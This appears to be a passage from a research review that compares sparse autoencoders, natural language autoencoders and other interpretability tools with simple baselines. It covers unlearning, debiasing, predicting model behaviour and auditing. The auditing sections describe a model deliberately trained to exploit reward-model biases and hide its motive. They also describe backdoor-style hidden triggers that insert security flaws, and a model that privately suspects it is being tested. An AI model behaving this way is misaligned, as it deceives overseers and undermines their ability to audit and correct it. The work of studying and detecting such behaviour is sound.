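CRISP also had the best overall score of the three methods in the other settings, which covered Gemma-2-2B and a set of cybersecurity questions. The overall score is the harmonic mean of five measures, and only one of them rewards forgetting. For cybersecurity, Gemma-2-2B scored 52.6 overall when unchanged and 49.0 after CRISP, so by this measure removing nothing would have been better. The biology results are more convincing because there was more knowledge to remove.

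It's less clear how much of CRISP's success comes from the SAE. RMU and ELM alter the whole activation vector, while CRISP targets a few directions and also trains on sentences meant to keep the model fluent on the topic. Repeating CRISP's training with a difference-in-means direction in place of the latents would show whether the SAE matters. The latents' published descriptions were also unreliable. One latent that CRISP selected in Gemma had a label about flowers but also responded to texts about viruses. Ashuach and colleagues leave open whether a determined attacker could recover the knowledge. *Model Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder Subspace Guided Projections* (2025) also combines the two approaches, using SAE directions to replace RMU's random direction with one unrelated to the topic.

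Making a model forget one person is harder than making it forget a subject. In *Neuralyzing the Trace*, Zehavi, Jourdan and Aïvodji (2026) used a benchmark of invented authors, in which a model has to forget some and remember the rest. Removing ordinary SAE latents damaged the model's knowledge of the authors it was meant to remember almost as much as its knowledge of those it was meant to forget.

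They trace part of the problem to the SAE's training loss. Suppose an activation vector is a sum of uncorrelated parts, one per concept. If E is the average squared size of a concept's part and C is the share of it that the SAE captures, the reconstruction error is

E₁(1 − C₁) + E₂(1 − C₂) + …

Capturing a little more of a large part therefore reduces the error more than capturing a little more of a small part. In a Qwen model, the three main directions of the background activations had about 329 times the energy of the three main directions left in the target activations after the researchers removed the background. By this rough measure, capturing an extra 0.3% of the background reduces the SAE's error as much as capturing the entire target.

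Zehavi and colleagues responded by training an SAE to separate each target author from the material the model should keep. It did much better than ordinary SAEs and was competitive with RMU and another fine-tuning method. However, this training requires examples of what to forget and what to keep, so it lacks ordinary SAEs' advantage of needing no labels.

The most dramatic results come from a method that doesn't remove any knowledge from the model. In *Test-Time Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder*, Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) trained a linear classifier on SAE latents to detect when a model is dealing with a forbidden topic. Their system, ARIA, then replaces the answer with "I don't know". Accuracy on hazardous cybersecurity questions fell to 0% for both models they tested. On the Gemma model, four methods that edit the weights left accuracy between 25% and 27%.

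But the Gemma model had started at only 32%, and guessing gives about 25%, so the weight-editing methods had already removed nearly all the measurable knowledge. ARIA scored lower because "I don't know" always counts as wrong. Its actual advantage was that it did less damage to general knowledge, which fell by 1.4 points, compared with 2.5 for RMU and 12.9 for the most damaging method. ARIA also remained effective when Li and colleagues rewrote the prompts, sampled 64 answers per question or trained the model further, though someone with a copy of the model could run it without the detector.

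The obvious baseline for ARIA is a linear probe or text classifier that triggers the same "I don't know". The main results compare ARIA only with methods that edit weights, and the earlier detection results give little reason to expect SAE latents to beat a probe here. ARIA's latents did help explain some of its false alarms. One latent responded to confident openings such as "The correct answer is", which were common in the training examples for the forbidden topic but unrelated to cybersecurity.

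### Regular expressions

In 2024, Karvonen and colleagues reported a success on a problem from a company rather than a benchmark. Benchify used language models to write software tests and did not want the tests to contain regular expressions, which are compact patterns for matching text. The company had already tried better prompts and a second model that rewrote the answers. The instructions were long, and changing them to prevent regular expressions made the model start breaking other rules.

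Karvonen and colleagues used SAE latents to detect when the model was writing a regular expression and to steer it away from doing so. This worked better than the baselines, including detecting and steering with directions from probes they trained on their own examples. Marks thought it would be the first known use of SAEs on a problem that arose in practice, if the result held up. He was surprised that steering with latents gave finer control than a prompt and caused so few side effects.

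He was less sure about the probes. He thought good training examples for this task were annoying to make but not fundamentally hard to get, and he put the chance that the researchers had just been unlucky with theirs at about 30%. He also expected the prompting problem to disappear as larger models got better at following long instructions.

Smith and colleagues count the Benchify case among the few successes with clear baselines, but consider such cases niche or contrived. The concept of a regular expression is simple, so an SAE can probably capture it easily. But an ordinary program can also detect regular expressions, so another baseline is to discard any answer that contains one and ask again. If 10% of answers break the rule, this takes an average of 1/0.9, or about 1.1, attempts per usable answer. With 20 independent rules of this kind, it would take 1/0.9²⁰, or about 8.2, but Benchify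 had trouble with only one rule.

Karvonen's team had not considered this baseline until readers suggested it, but then expected it to do well. The SAE method had not gone into production at that point. The team said it was now looking for tasks where steering would have less competition because a program cannot check the output by matching text.

### Gender in a job classifier

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, removed an unwanted clue, gender, from a classifier meant to identify professions. They trained a linear classifier on the activations of Pythia-70M, a very small language model, to tell professors from nurses in short professional biographies from the Bias in Bios dataset. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so the labels matched gender as well as profession. On test data with equal numbers of male and female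 professors and nurses, the classifier's answers matched the person's profession 61.9% of the time and their gender 87.4% of the time.

Their method, SHIFT, begins by finding the latents that most affect the classifier's output. The researchers read texts that activated each of the 67 it found and judged 55 irrelevant to the profession, many because they concerned gender. They set those 55 to zero and, in a second version, also retrained the classifier on the original biased data. Accuracy rose to 88.5% without retraining and 93.1% with it, the latter about the same as for a classifier trained on balanced data.

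*SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes* describes a much simpler method, which is to delete pronouns and titles such as "Mr" from the biographies and train an ordinary classifier on the remaining text. The last column of the table gives the lowest accuracy among the four groups.

| Method | Accuracy on profession | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9% | 24.4% |
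| Switching off 55 neurons, chosen with balanced labels | 75.5% | 41.5% |
| Switching off only 10 latents at the word-embedding stage | 85.6% | 72.3% |
| Deleting gendered words, classifier at layer 4 | 86.5% | – |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1% | 89.0% |
| Deleting gendered words, classifier at layer 1 | 93.7% | 89.2% |
| Classifier trained on balanced labels | 93.0% | 91.9% |

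At layer 4, which SHIFT used, deleting words did slightly worse than SHIFT without retraining and clearly worse than SHIFT with retraining. At layer 1, deleting words matched the best SHIFT result. A strict comparison would choose each method's layer without using the test data, but deleting words worked well enough to show that the task doesn't require an SAE.

The ten latents at the word-embedding stage help explain why. At that stage the model has not yet combined each token with its neighbours, so these latents can represent little more than individual words. Switching them off gave most of SHIFT's improvement. Switching off only the other 45 gave 84% accuracy overall but 58.5% for the worst group. On this task, SHIFT seems to have worked largely by deleting gendered words inside the model.

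Marks agrees that the word-deletion result refutes the claim that SHIFT beats other methods, which he distinguishes from the claim that SHIFT works as intended. The result also made him less confident that SHIFT would work on harder tasks, since it might fail wherever deleting words fails. He considers the results without the word-embedding latents only very weak evidence that SHIFT would work more generally.

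Marks still defends the idea behind SHIFT. He finds it less impressive that the method discovered the classifier's reliance on gender than that it removed this reliance without labelled data that separates gender from profession. He knows of only one other technique that can do this, the concept bottleneck, which makes the classifier work from scores for a list of named concepts. In the original study, its accuracy was 83.3% on profession and 67.7% for the worst group, both lower than SHIFT's.

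Deleting words doesn't need such labels either, but it does need a list of words that carry the unwanted clue, which is short for gender. Marks is more interested in cases such as a model that gives the answer its user believes when it should give the answer the model itself believes. If the two answers agree throughout the training data, neither the labels nor a list of words can separate them. One commenter doubted that this would happen often in practice, because researchers could spend their effort on making examples where the two answers differ instead of on interpretability.

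Nobody had yet tested SHIFT on a problem like that when the word-deletion results appeared. *SAEBench* (2025) includes scores based on SHIFT and on the unlearning experiments of Farrell and colleagues, but it uses them to rank SAEs against each other, so the top-ranked SAE can still do worse than RMU or a list of pronouns.

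## Predicting what a model will do without looking inside it

Switching off latents can show how to change a behaviour without showing when it will occur. Someone with a good mechanistic explanation should also be able to predict the model's output on a new or altered input better than someone who has seen only inputs and past outputs.

Researchers call this property counterfactual simulatability. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) describes a test in two steps. A predictor P, which can be a person or a language model, sees an input x, the model's answer y and an altered input x′, and predicts the answer to x′. It then predicts again with the explanation e:

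ŷ₁ = P(x, y, x′)

ŷ₂ = P(x, y, e, x′)

The explanation's contribution is the improvement from ŷ₁ to ŷ₂. Good first predictions leave less room for improvement, so Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, divide the improvement by the room that was left:

gain = (accuracy with e − accuracy without e) / (1 − accuracy without e)

A gain of 1 means the explanation makes every prediction correct, and a negative gain means it makes predictions worse. By the same formula, if an explanation correctly predicts whether the model will refuse for 920 of 1,000 prompts, and a surrogate does so for 910, the explanation's gain is about 0.11.

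The altered input has to be close to the original. Suppose a model outputs that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea, and the explanation is that it compared their weights. If the altered question is about a pea and a dollar bill, the predictor also needs the model's estimate of a dollar bill's weight, which the explanation doesn't include.

An explanation can face several rivals, listed here roughly from weakest to strongest.

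| Rival | What it needs | What beating it shows |
|---|---|---|
| The most common answer | A tally of past outputs | The explanation takes the input into account |
| Word statistics | Training text, or a log of inputs and outputs | It captures more than familiar phrases |
| Another language model asked to guess | The text of the input, and perhaps the reply | It adds something that a capable reader would miss |
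| A surrogate fine-tuned on the target's behaviour | Thousands of past inputs and outputs | It adds something that past behaviour doesn't reveal |
| Running the model on samples | The model and a supply of inputs | It is cheaper or more accurate than direct measurement |

### Counting word sequences

A very simple way to predict a language model's next token is to count which token most often followed the same words in its training data. Nguyen (2024), in *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, measured how often such counts agree with a model of 160 million weights trained on short children's stories. Each rule looks at up to seven recent tokens and keeps, ignores or replaces each one with a wildcard. After "the tired dog", one rule counts what followed exactly those words, and another counts what followed "the", any word, and "dog". For a pattern α, the predicted probability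 of the next token t is

R(t) = (times t followed α) / (times any token followed α)

There are 378 distinct rules of this kind. On 100 unseen stories, the best rule's top prediction matched the model's 78% of the time, or 79% when the best rule was chosen by a different measure. For a larger model trained on Wikipedia, the figure was 68%.

Nguyen chose the best rule for each token after seeing the model's prediction, so these figures don't measure how well the rules forecast what the model will do. For this reason, Nguyen calls the rules descriptions of the model's predictions, not explanations of them. A single rule fixed in advance did much worse.

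| Available counts | When the rule is chosen | Agreement with the model |
|---|---|---|
| The longest recent sequence that occurs in the training data | In advance | 56.7% |
| Recent sequences of any length up to seven tokens | Afterwards | 65.6% |
| All 378 rules | Afterwards | 78.0% |

The 56.7% and 65.6% scores use the same counts, so hindsight alone adds about nine points. Some of the further rise to 78% probably comes from hindsight too, since a longer list of rules gives more chances of a match. An explanation used to predict outputs in advance therefore has to beat 56.7% on this model. If researchers adjust the explanation after seeing each output, 78% is the fairer comparison.

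The strength of this baseline also depends on how long the model has trained. Early in training, the model's predictions moved towards the rules, but later they moved away from those that use four tokens or fewer. Nguyen doesn't expect such rules to account for what the best language models do, like writing a long rhyming poem on request. Word counts are a stronger baseline for explanations of small models, which are easier to study in detail.

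### A language model that reads only the text

A capable language model can often predict another model's answer from the same input. Li and colleagues used this as the baseline for two methods that translate activations into words. Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) trains a second model, the verbalizer, to answer questions about the target model's activations for a whole input. Patchscopes inserts the activations for a single token into the verbalizer, which needs no training if it is a copy of the target model.

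On average, neither method beat the same model given only the text, though LIT matched it on Llama 3.1 8B, where both scored 0.64. Patchscopes came last, even though it produced one output for each layer of the verbalizer and the researchers counted a question as correct if any of those outputs contained the answer.

They then checked whether activations contain enough of the input for a verbalizer to answer from the text alone. They trained a separate model on 8.8 million passages to reconstruct a text from its activations at one layer, and then gave the reconstructed text to Llama. With the activations for every token, this two-step method also averaged 0.64. With one token's activations, it averaged about 0.31 using the better of two reconstruction models, somewhat below the 0.38 for Patchscopes. A good score on these questions therefore can't rule out that verbalizers work by recovering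 the text, although this experiment doesn't prove that they do.

A more informative test needs facts that the target has learned and the verbalizer hasn't. Li and colleagues invented a set of people, gave each a country, a favourite food and four other attributes, and fine-tuned a target model on their biographies. In one version, the attributes were typical for people with such names. LIT gave the right country 72% of the time, compared with 36% for the text alone. When they shuffled the attributes among the people and trained a new target, LIT's accuracy on countries fell to 3%, so its earlier answers had mostly been based on the names.

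In another version, both the names and the attributes were made up. The table gives average accuracy over the six attributes.

| Which model learned the facts | LIT | Patchscopes |
|---|---|---|
| Only the target | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Both models | 0.24 | 0.35 |
| Only the verbalizer | 0.27 | 0.37 |

The methods scored as well when only the verbalizer had learned the facts as when both models had. If they reported what the target had learned, they would have scored about zero in the first case. The zero scores when only the target had learned the facts are less conclusive, because that test had more possible answers, which made correct guesses less likely. The facts may also have been hard for any method to extract from the activations. When both models had learned them, a linear probe on the target's activations averaged only 0.25, with at most ten possible answers per attribute.

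Questions about facts are an indirect test of whether a method explains behaviour. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly. They collected unexpected replies to prompts drawn mostly from real chatbot conversations, and had an AI agent look for the causes by editing the prompts. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of numbers that a short function could return in 26 of 30 replies. When the agent renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30.

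For Gemma, these experiments produced 1,294 claims of the form "this edit would change how often the behaviour occurs". The researchers counted a claim as true if the rate changed by at least 50 percentage points and false if it changed by at most 15. Claude Opus 4.8 read the conversation and estimated the probability that each claim was true, with or without a tool for reading Gemma's activations.

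| What the predictor could use | AUROC |
|---|---|
| The conversation only | 0.814 |
| Also SAE latents and their labels | 0.812 |
| Also an activation oracle, which answers questions about activations | 0.810 |
| Also a natural language autoencoder, which describes activations in free text | 0.808 |

GPT-5.5 did not benefit from the tools either. Gemini 3.1 Pro did worse with two of them, falling from 0.793 to 0.746 with the SAE and to 0.654 with the natural language autoencoder. Changing the number of tool calls didn't help, and neither did using another model to improve the prompts overnight.

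The tools' output usually mentioned both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, but rarely connected them. A judge model found that the natural language autoencoder's descriptions explicitly stated the cause for only three of 479 true claims. In one failure, Gemma had copied the name of a streaming channel, "xqc", from a default value in an unrelated tool. The autoencoder's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, which led the predictor to predict incorrectly that changing the default would make no difference.

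The tools in this test could only read activations. A predictor that could edit the prompt or alter the activations could have run the experiment, or something close to it, instead of predicting the result. But this restriction also rules out the interventions that researchers normally use to test a proposed mechanism. The result counts against general-purpose tools for reading activations, but an explanation that traces how the weights produce one particular behaviour might do better.

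### Explanations from the model itself

Asking a model why it gave an answer may help someone predict its behavior, even though the reply doesn't reveal its mechanism, and asking takes very little work. Mayne and colleagues tested this on 18 models with yes-or-no questions from seven datasets, such as whether a patient has heart disease. Five language models, several of them also among the 18, predicted the tested models' answers to altered inputs. Each altered input was a real record that differed from the original in at most two features.

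Every model's explanations helped, with gains of 11% to 37%. A gain of 100% was impossible because the models sometimes answer the same question differently. For Qwen3-32B, the researchers estimate that a perfect predictor could have gained only about 78%. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) ran a similar two-step test with people as well as language models and also reported positive results.

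To find out how much of the gain depends on a model's access to itself, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a different family of models that had given the same answer. The average gain was then 28% to 33%, compared with 30% to 36% for the model's own explanations. The models' own explanations did better by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points in all five families, so the advantage is probably real. But about nine tenths of the gain remained when the explanation came from a model with no access to the one it was explaining. A mechanistic explanation should therefore have to beat another model's guess at the reason, which is harder than beating no explanation.

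Depending on the model, 5% to 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car kill four men rather than swerve and kill four women. Its stated reason was a preference for not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved.

These datasets also suit a baseline that needs even less computation. Most cases are described by a handful of categories, such as age group and type of chest pain, so a small statistical model fitted to a few hundred of the original model's past answers might predict the next one well.

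### A surrogate trained on the model's behaviour

A language model that guesses a target model's behaviour from the text has little information about the target's habits, but fine-tuning can supply some. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) compared the predictions of models fine-tuned in this way with the target's predictions about itself. The models predicted simple properties of an answer that the target had not yet given, such as its second character or whether it would favour a short-term option. The researchers fine-tuned each target on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour and trained a second model on the same examples. They then tested both on six datasets that neither had trained on.

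| Target | Target predicting itself | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

More data didn't close the gap. GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama barely improved after 10,000 examples, levelling off at 35.2%. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o predicted its own behavior correctly 32.6% of the time. This is weak evidence of self-knowledge, because it was only slightly better than the baseline of always giving the most common answer for that type of question.

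So the target had information that its surrogate did not get from the examples, which need not be an explanation. Binder and colleagues suggest that the model may work out its answer internally and then read off the second character, which would amount to running itself. That would fit the models' failure on longer outputs. For instance, when asked to predict the main character's name in a story they would write, they did no better than always guessing the most common answer.

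The surrogate might also have been stronger if it had been trained to reproduce the target's whole answer, with an ordinary program picking out the second character. Instead, it had to name that character directly, without writing out the answer.

The target's advantage also disappears on some tasks. Llama correctly predicted whether it would give in to a hint or a follow-up such as "Are you sure?" 74.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, trained on Llama's behaviour, was correct 76.5% of the time. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on about 24,000 claims about prompt edits, with the claims concerning either the model itself or the other model, and also found no advantage. They suggest that the advantage may be fragile, or that more varied tasks need more training data before it appears. Another possible explanation is that surrogates do worst on arbitrary details, such as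 the exact word a model picks, and better when the conversation contains a visible reason for the behaviour.

### Running the model on samples

If the input is known and the model is available, the obvious way to find out what the model will do is to run it. Binder et al. and Karvonen et al. both acknowledge that their prediction tasks are therefore useless in themselves. An explanation becomes useful when running the model would be dangerous or too expensive, when nobody has the relevant inputs, or when the question concerns more inputs than anyone can try.

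The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of AI alignment, concentrates on questions about very many inputs. Suppose researchers want a network's average output over some distribution of inputs. They can run the network M on N random inputs and take the mean:

estimate = (M(x₁) + M(x₂) + … + M(x_N)) / N

The expected squared error of this estimate is

Var(M(x)) / N

where Var(M(x)) is the variance of the output from one input to another. Halving the typical error therefore takes four times as many runs.

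Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) proposes that every network should have an explanation, not much longer than its list of weights, that lets a mechanistic algorithm match the error of sampling in the same computing time. The algorithm has to deduce the average output from the network's structure. If it tries 100 inputs and gets an output of 1 each time, it may not assume that other inputs will also give 1.

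These explanations are meant for algorithms, and people may find them as hard to read as the weights. An explanation could also state the network's average output without explaining it. To prevent this, ARC requires the algorithm to answer randomly chosen questions about the network, because a short explanation could not list all the answers in advance.

ARC aims to match sampling in the worst case but expects to do much better on networks with a lot of structure. Suppose an output is catastrophic only if three independent conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million, so the probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. Sampling would need about 10¹⁸ runs to measure this, but someone who knows the structure can estimate each condition's probability with about a million runs and multiply the results.

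The best results so far are for networks with random weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies multilayer perceptrons, simple networks in which each layer multiplies its input by a matrix and applies a function such as ReLU to each result. The method starts with the mean and covariances of the inputs and calculates how each layer changes them, without running any input through the network. More detailed versions also track higher-order cumulants, statistics that describe how far the activations depart from a normal distribution.

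For networks with 256 units per layer, they compared squared errors at equal numbers of arithmetic operations.

| Hidden layers | Best mechanistic methods compared with sampling |
|---|---|
| 2 | Error about 1,000 times smaller |
| 4 | Error about 10 to 100 times smaller |
| 8 | Worse than sampling in the most detailed version |

Because sampling error is proportional to 1/N, sampling would need about 1,000 times as many runs to make up for a 1,000-fold advantage. Quasi-Monte Carlo, which spreads the samples more evenly, improved on ordinary sampling by a factor of only about 1 to 10. The researchers also proved that their method is faster than sampling by a factor proportional to the network's width, for a fixed depth and under certain conditions on the activation functions and accuracy.

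Counting only arithmetic operations makes the current software look more efficient than it is, because other steps take up most of its running time. The larger limitation is that the guarantees apply to random networks, and training gives networks structure that these methods don't yet capture. ARC and the competition platform AIcrowd are running a contest to improve the estimates, with at least $100,000 in prizes according to Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*. The contest also uses random networks, which are 32 layers deep according to *A technique census of Phase 1*, a survey of the published entries. That is well beyond the depth at which the 2026 method began to lose. AIcrowd describes methods for trained networks as the ultimate goal.

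### Where a surrogate should fail

A surrogate has the least relevant data to learn from when inputs are rare, when the model or its circumstances have changed, or when a behaviour's trigger never appears in the past data. The evidence that explanations do better than surrogates varies a lot between these cases.

If a model misbehaves on one input in a million, 10,000 random tests have a 99% chance of missing the misbehaviour. If they do, a surrogate fitted to those tests will have no examples of it to learn from. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) gives this as a reason to look for mechanistic estimates of the probability of a catastrophe.

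Random networks provide some direct evidence that mechanistic estimates can clearly beat black-box measurement, though these networks have not learned to do anything. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues estimated the probability that an output unit would exceed a threshold, using about as much computation as 5,695 samples. With that many samples, sampling does worse than guessing zero when the probability is below 1 in 5,695. The mechanistic estimate had a typical error of under 30% for probabilities 100 times smaller than that, or about two in a million. It continued to beat the other methods they tried until the probability was nearly 10,000 times smaller than 1 in 5,695.

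The evidence on changed conditions is more mixed. Binder and colleagues trained GPT-4o to predict its own behaviour, then fine-tuned it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On prompts where this changed its answers, its predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time, although they had not trained it to predict the new behaviour. A surrogate fitted to the old answers could not have followed this change without new data. But the model itself adapted here, and an explanation written by researchers might also have gone out of date.

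A surrogate trained only on a model's behaviour can still work when prompts come from a new source. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen models on records of their own behaviour, mostly from ordinary conversations. The models' predictions remained about as good as those of Claude Opus 4.8 on conversations from a very different source, an automated tool for provoking misbehaviour. Researchers who expect an explanation to predict better under some change should specify the change and test both methods on it.

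The argument for looking inside is strongest for hidden triggers. Two models could give identical answers to every logged prompt even though one of them inserts a security flaw into its code whenever it sees a certain phrase. A surrogate fitted to the log would make the same predictions for both, so it would be wrong about at least one of them when the phrase appears. The difference between the models lies in their weights, but current tools may not be able to find it. Karvonen and colleagues' negative result concerns behaviour that arose naturally and had causes visible in the prompt. They point out that the same kinds of tools have helped auditors when researchers deliberately trained a model to hide something.

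## Finding problems nobody has specified: audits with and without access to internals

An auditor who suspects that a model is hiding something usually doesn't know what it is. Linear probes, steering vectors and fine-tuning need a target, but an auditor can look through an SAE's active latents for anything suspicious without one. The main alternatives to SAEs here also work without a target, and include questioning the model in many different ways, searching its training data, and having a language model read the audited model's output and report anything odd.

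### When the concept is the answer

*Position* attributes the mixed record of SAEs to a difference between tasks. In AxBench and the 113 classification tasks, where SAEs lost, the researchers supplied the concept and each method had to detect or produce it. SAEs have done better when the task was to find the concept that answers a question, such as what makes people click on a headline. Researchers may already be familiar with that concept, surprise for example, without knowing that it predicts clicks.

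The paper's main evidence comes from a study by Movva, one of its authors, and colleagues. They trained an SAE on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that each summarise a whole text, and kept the latents that predicted an outcome such as a headline's popularity. A language model described each of these latents, and each description became a hypothesis about the outcome. The method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than methods based on raw embeddings, language model prompting, topic models or counts of word sequences. Raters also found its hypotheses more helpful.

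Unreliable latents are more useful for discovery than for detection. A latent that responded to only half of the headlines about protests would make a poor detector, but it could still suggest that protests attract readers. The researcher could then test that idea by labeling the headlines directly, without using the latent again.

The argument fits the published results, but losing to baselines at detection doesn't show that SAEs are good at discovery, which has to be tested against its own baselines. In the online discussion of the Google DeepMind study, a commenter replying to Marks compares SAEs to clustering algorithms and is unsure whether SAEs suggest better hypotheses than black-box techniques, which don't require expensive training beforehand. Marks attributes only about 35% of interpretability's expected value to finding problems nobody anticipated. He expects more value from cases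 where the problem is known but no data can isolate it, as in his work on the job classifier.

### Faults in datasets

Faults in labelled datasets are among the simplest unknown problems. Smith and colleagues learned from SAE latents that only the harmless prompts in their dataset contained questions. Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar fault by reading the text on which a linear probe scored highest. In their dataset, AI-written texts ended with a full stop more often than the other texts did. They report that SAEs at first seemed promising for detecting spurious correlations and poor-quality data, but that simple baselines did about as well.

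The probe didn't need a description of the fault because the labels already reflected it. If full stops separate the two classes, training makes the probe more sensitive to full stops, and anyone who reads its highest-scoring texts can notice this. A bag-of-words classifier that counted punctuation would probably have exposed the question marks in the same way.

An SAE may have a clearer advantage when a dataset contains several patterns. *Position* cites a study that used SAEs on human preference ratings of the kind used to train chatbots. In that study, raters often preferred toxic replies and often rejected replies that emphasised environmental sustainability. A linear probe trained on the ratings would combine these preferences into a single direction, whereas an SAE can list them separately. A language model that reads pairs of replies can also produce such a list, so it would be the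 baseline for an SAE to outperform.

### The auditing game and semantic search

The search is harder when the fault could be anywhere in a model's training. Anthropic's auditing game of March 2025 tested such a search on a model that researchers had given a hidden motive. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how they made the model from Claude Haiku 3.5. They first trained it on documents about an invented Oxford study of reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training. The study listed 52 biases supposedly shared by all reward models, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate and an aversion to advising people to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of them and to conceal why.

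To win, an auditor has to find the motive behind all these habits, which is to do whatever the model believes reward models score highly. The chocolate is only a symptom of that motive, so noticing it is not enough. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams that played the game succeeded.

Access to the training data was crucial to these successes. SAEs and other interpretability tools helped mainly by letting auditors trace the model's odd behaviour to the documents that had caused it. But semantic search, which ranks documents by how close their meaning is to a query, was also a good baseline. Marks takes this mainly as evidence that training data is easier to understand without interpretability than he had realised, and that interpretability is therefore less necessary.

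A later Anthropic experiment replaced the human teams with AI agents. The agents could succeed with an SAE trained on the planted documents, but failed with one trained without them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore worry that SAEs may serve as a complicated form of semantic search. If so, an SAE would help least when the incriminating data are missing or very rare, which is when an auditor most needs an alternative to searching.

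### Describing activations in words

In May 2026 Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which replace the SAE's dictionary with ordinary text. An NLA consists of two modified copies of the target model. The verbalizer receives an activation vector h in place of a token and writes a description of it. The reconstructor sees only the description and produces a vector ĥ. Training adjusts both copies to minimise the average rebuilding error:

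L = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer's output is text, so the error can't pass back through it as a gradient. The researchers use reinforcement learning instead. For the open models, they sample several descriptions of the same activation vector and reinforce those that lead to smaller errors. They report quality as the fraction of variance explained:

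FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the mean activation vector, so always guessing the mean scores 0 and perfect reconstruction scores 1.

This loss doesn't reward descriptions for being readable or true, and the two copies could in principle develop a private code. To make that less likely, the researchers first fine-tune both copies on text summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, which gives an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4. Further training raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points or translating them into French lowers the score only slightly, so the reconstructor seems to rely mostly on the ordinary meaning of the descriptions.

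Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested NLAs on the model from the auditing game. They used an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor because it had no knowledge of the original game. The agent could talk to the target in every run, and different runs also gave it an SAE, an NLA or a search tool for the training data. The researchers trained the SAE and the NLA at the same layer, on generic text that excluded the planted documents. Claude Opus 4.6 graded the final reports, counting a report as a success if it established that the model had knowledge of its biases as a documented flaw in reward models. The success rates for runs without access to the training data come from Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026).

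| Training data the auditor could search | Result |
|---|---|
| None | 12–15% wins with an NLA, under 3% without one, even with other interpretability tools |
| All of it | The NLA raised the win rate, and the SAE did not |
| Only the early data, including the planted documents | Search alone did well, and the NLA added nothing |

Auditing agents with only the early data did better than those with all of it, because they expected the problem to come from later training and searched the later data when they had it. With only the early data, they often searched for "reward model" and found the planted documents almost immediately. A well-aimed search was therefore a very strong baseline, and the NLA's advantage was clearest where no search was possible.

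Even there, the auditor failed at least 85% of the time, and some design choices helped the NLA. The researchers placed it at a layer where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias. NLAs at a later layer mentioned particular biases but not the motive. The researchers also changed an earlier grading rubric that had given too little credit to evidence from a model's internals, and checked the new rubric against 22 reports they had graded by hand. The change is reasonable, but it most affects reports based on tools like the NLA. The NLA didn't significantly increase the number of odd habits the auditor found.

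The verbalizer also began as a copy of the target, so its own weights contained traces of the planted documents. Li and colleagues had found that a verbalizer's output can reflect knowledge in its own weights instead of information in the activations. This may not matter to an auditor, since the knowledge came from the target either way. Researchers could test how much the NLA's output depends on the activations by repeating the audit with a verbalizer copied from the ordinary Haiku 3.5.

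The main fault Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge is that the NLA's descriptions include made-up details. One description quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the passage. Another, of a text about Korean historical records, named a source that the text did not mention. The researchers found that claims about a text's theme were true more often than claims about specific details, and that true claims were more likely to recur at several tokens. They recommend reading the descriptions for repeated themes and confirming any finding by another method. More training didn't reduce the rate of false claims. An auditor can easily check claims about the input against the text, but nobody can check claims about the model's reasoning as directly.

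In one real investigation, researchers used the NLA this way to study why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian long before the answer began, and suggested that the model took the user for a native Russian speaker. The only obvious clue in the prompt was the word "vodka", but the model still replied in Russian after the researchers changed it to "champagne". They suspected that the training data contained questions translated into English with answers left in the original language, and later found such data. The descriptions gave them a reason to look for translated prompts, though someone might have had the same idea from the odd replies alone.

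NLAs also suggest that Opus 4.6 suspects it is being tested more often than it says. In a test of destructive behaviour while coding, the descriptions showed this suspicion in 16% of cases, although the model never mentioned it. The figure was 26% on a popular coding benchmark and under 1% on real conversations. Someone reading the model's written reasoning would have missed most of these cases. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that a linear probe, or asking the model afterwards whether it was being tested, might detect the same suspicion. They prefer NLAs to asking because a model could lie, or the question could prompt inferences it hadn't made earlier.

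An NLA needs much more compute than a probe. Training one for Gemma-3-27B took a day and a half on 16 high-end GPUs, not counting the preliminary fine-tuning. The trained NLA generates about 500 tokens for each activation vector, so applying it to the whole of a long conversation is impractical.

### AuditBench

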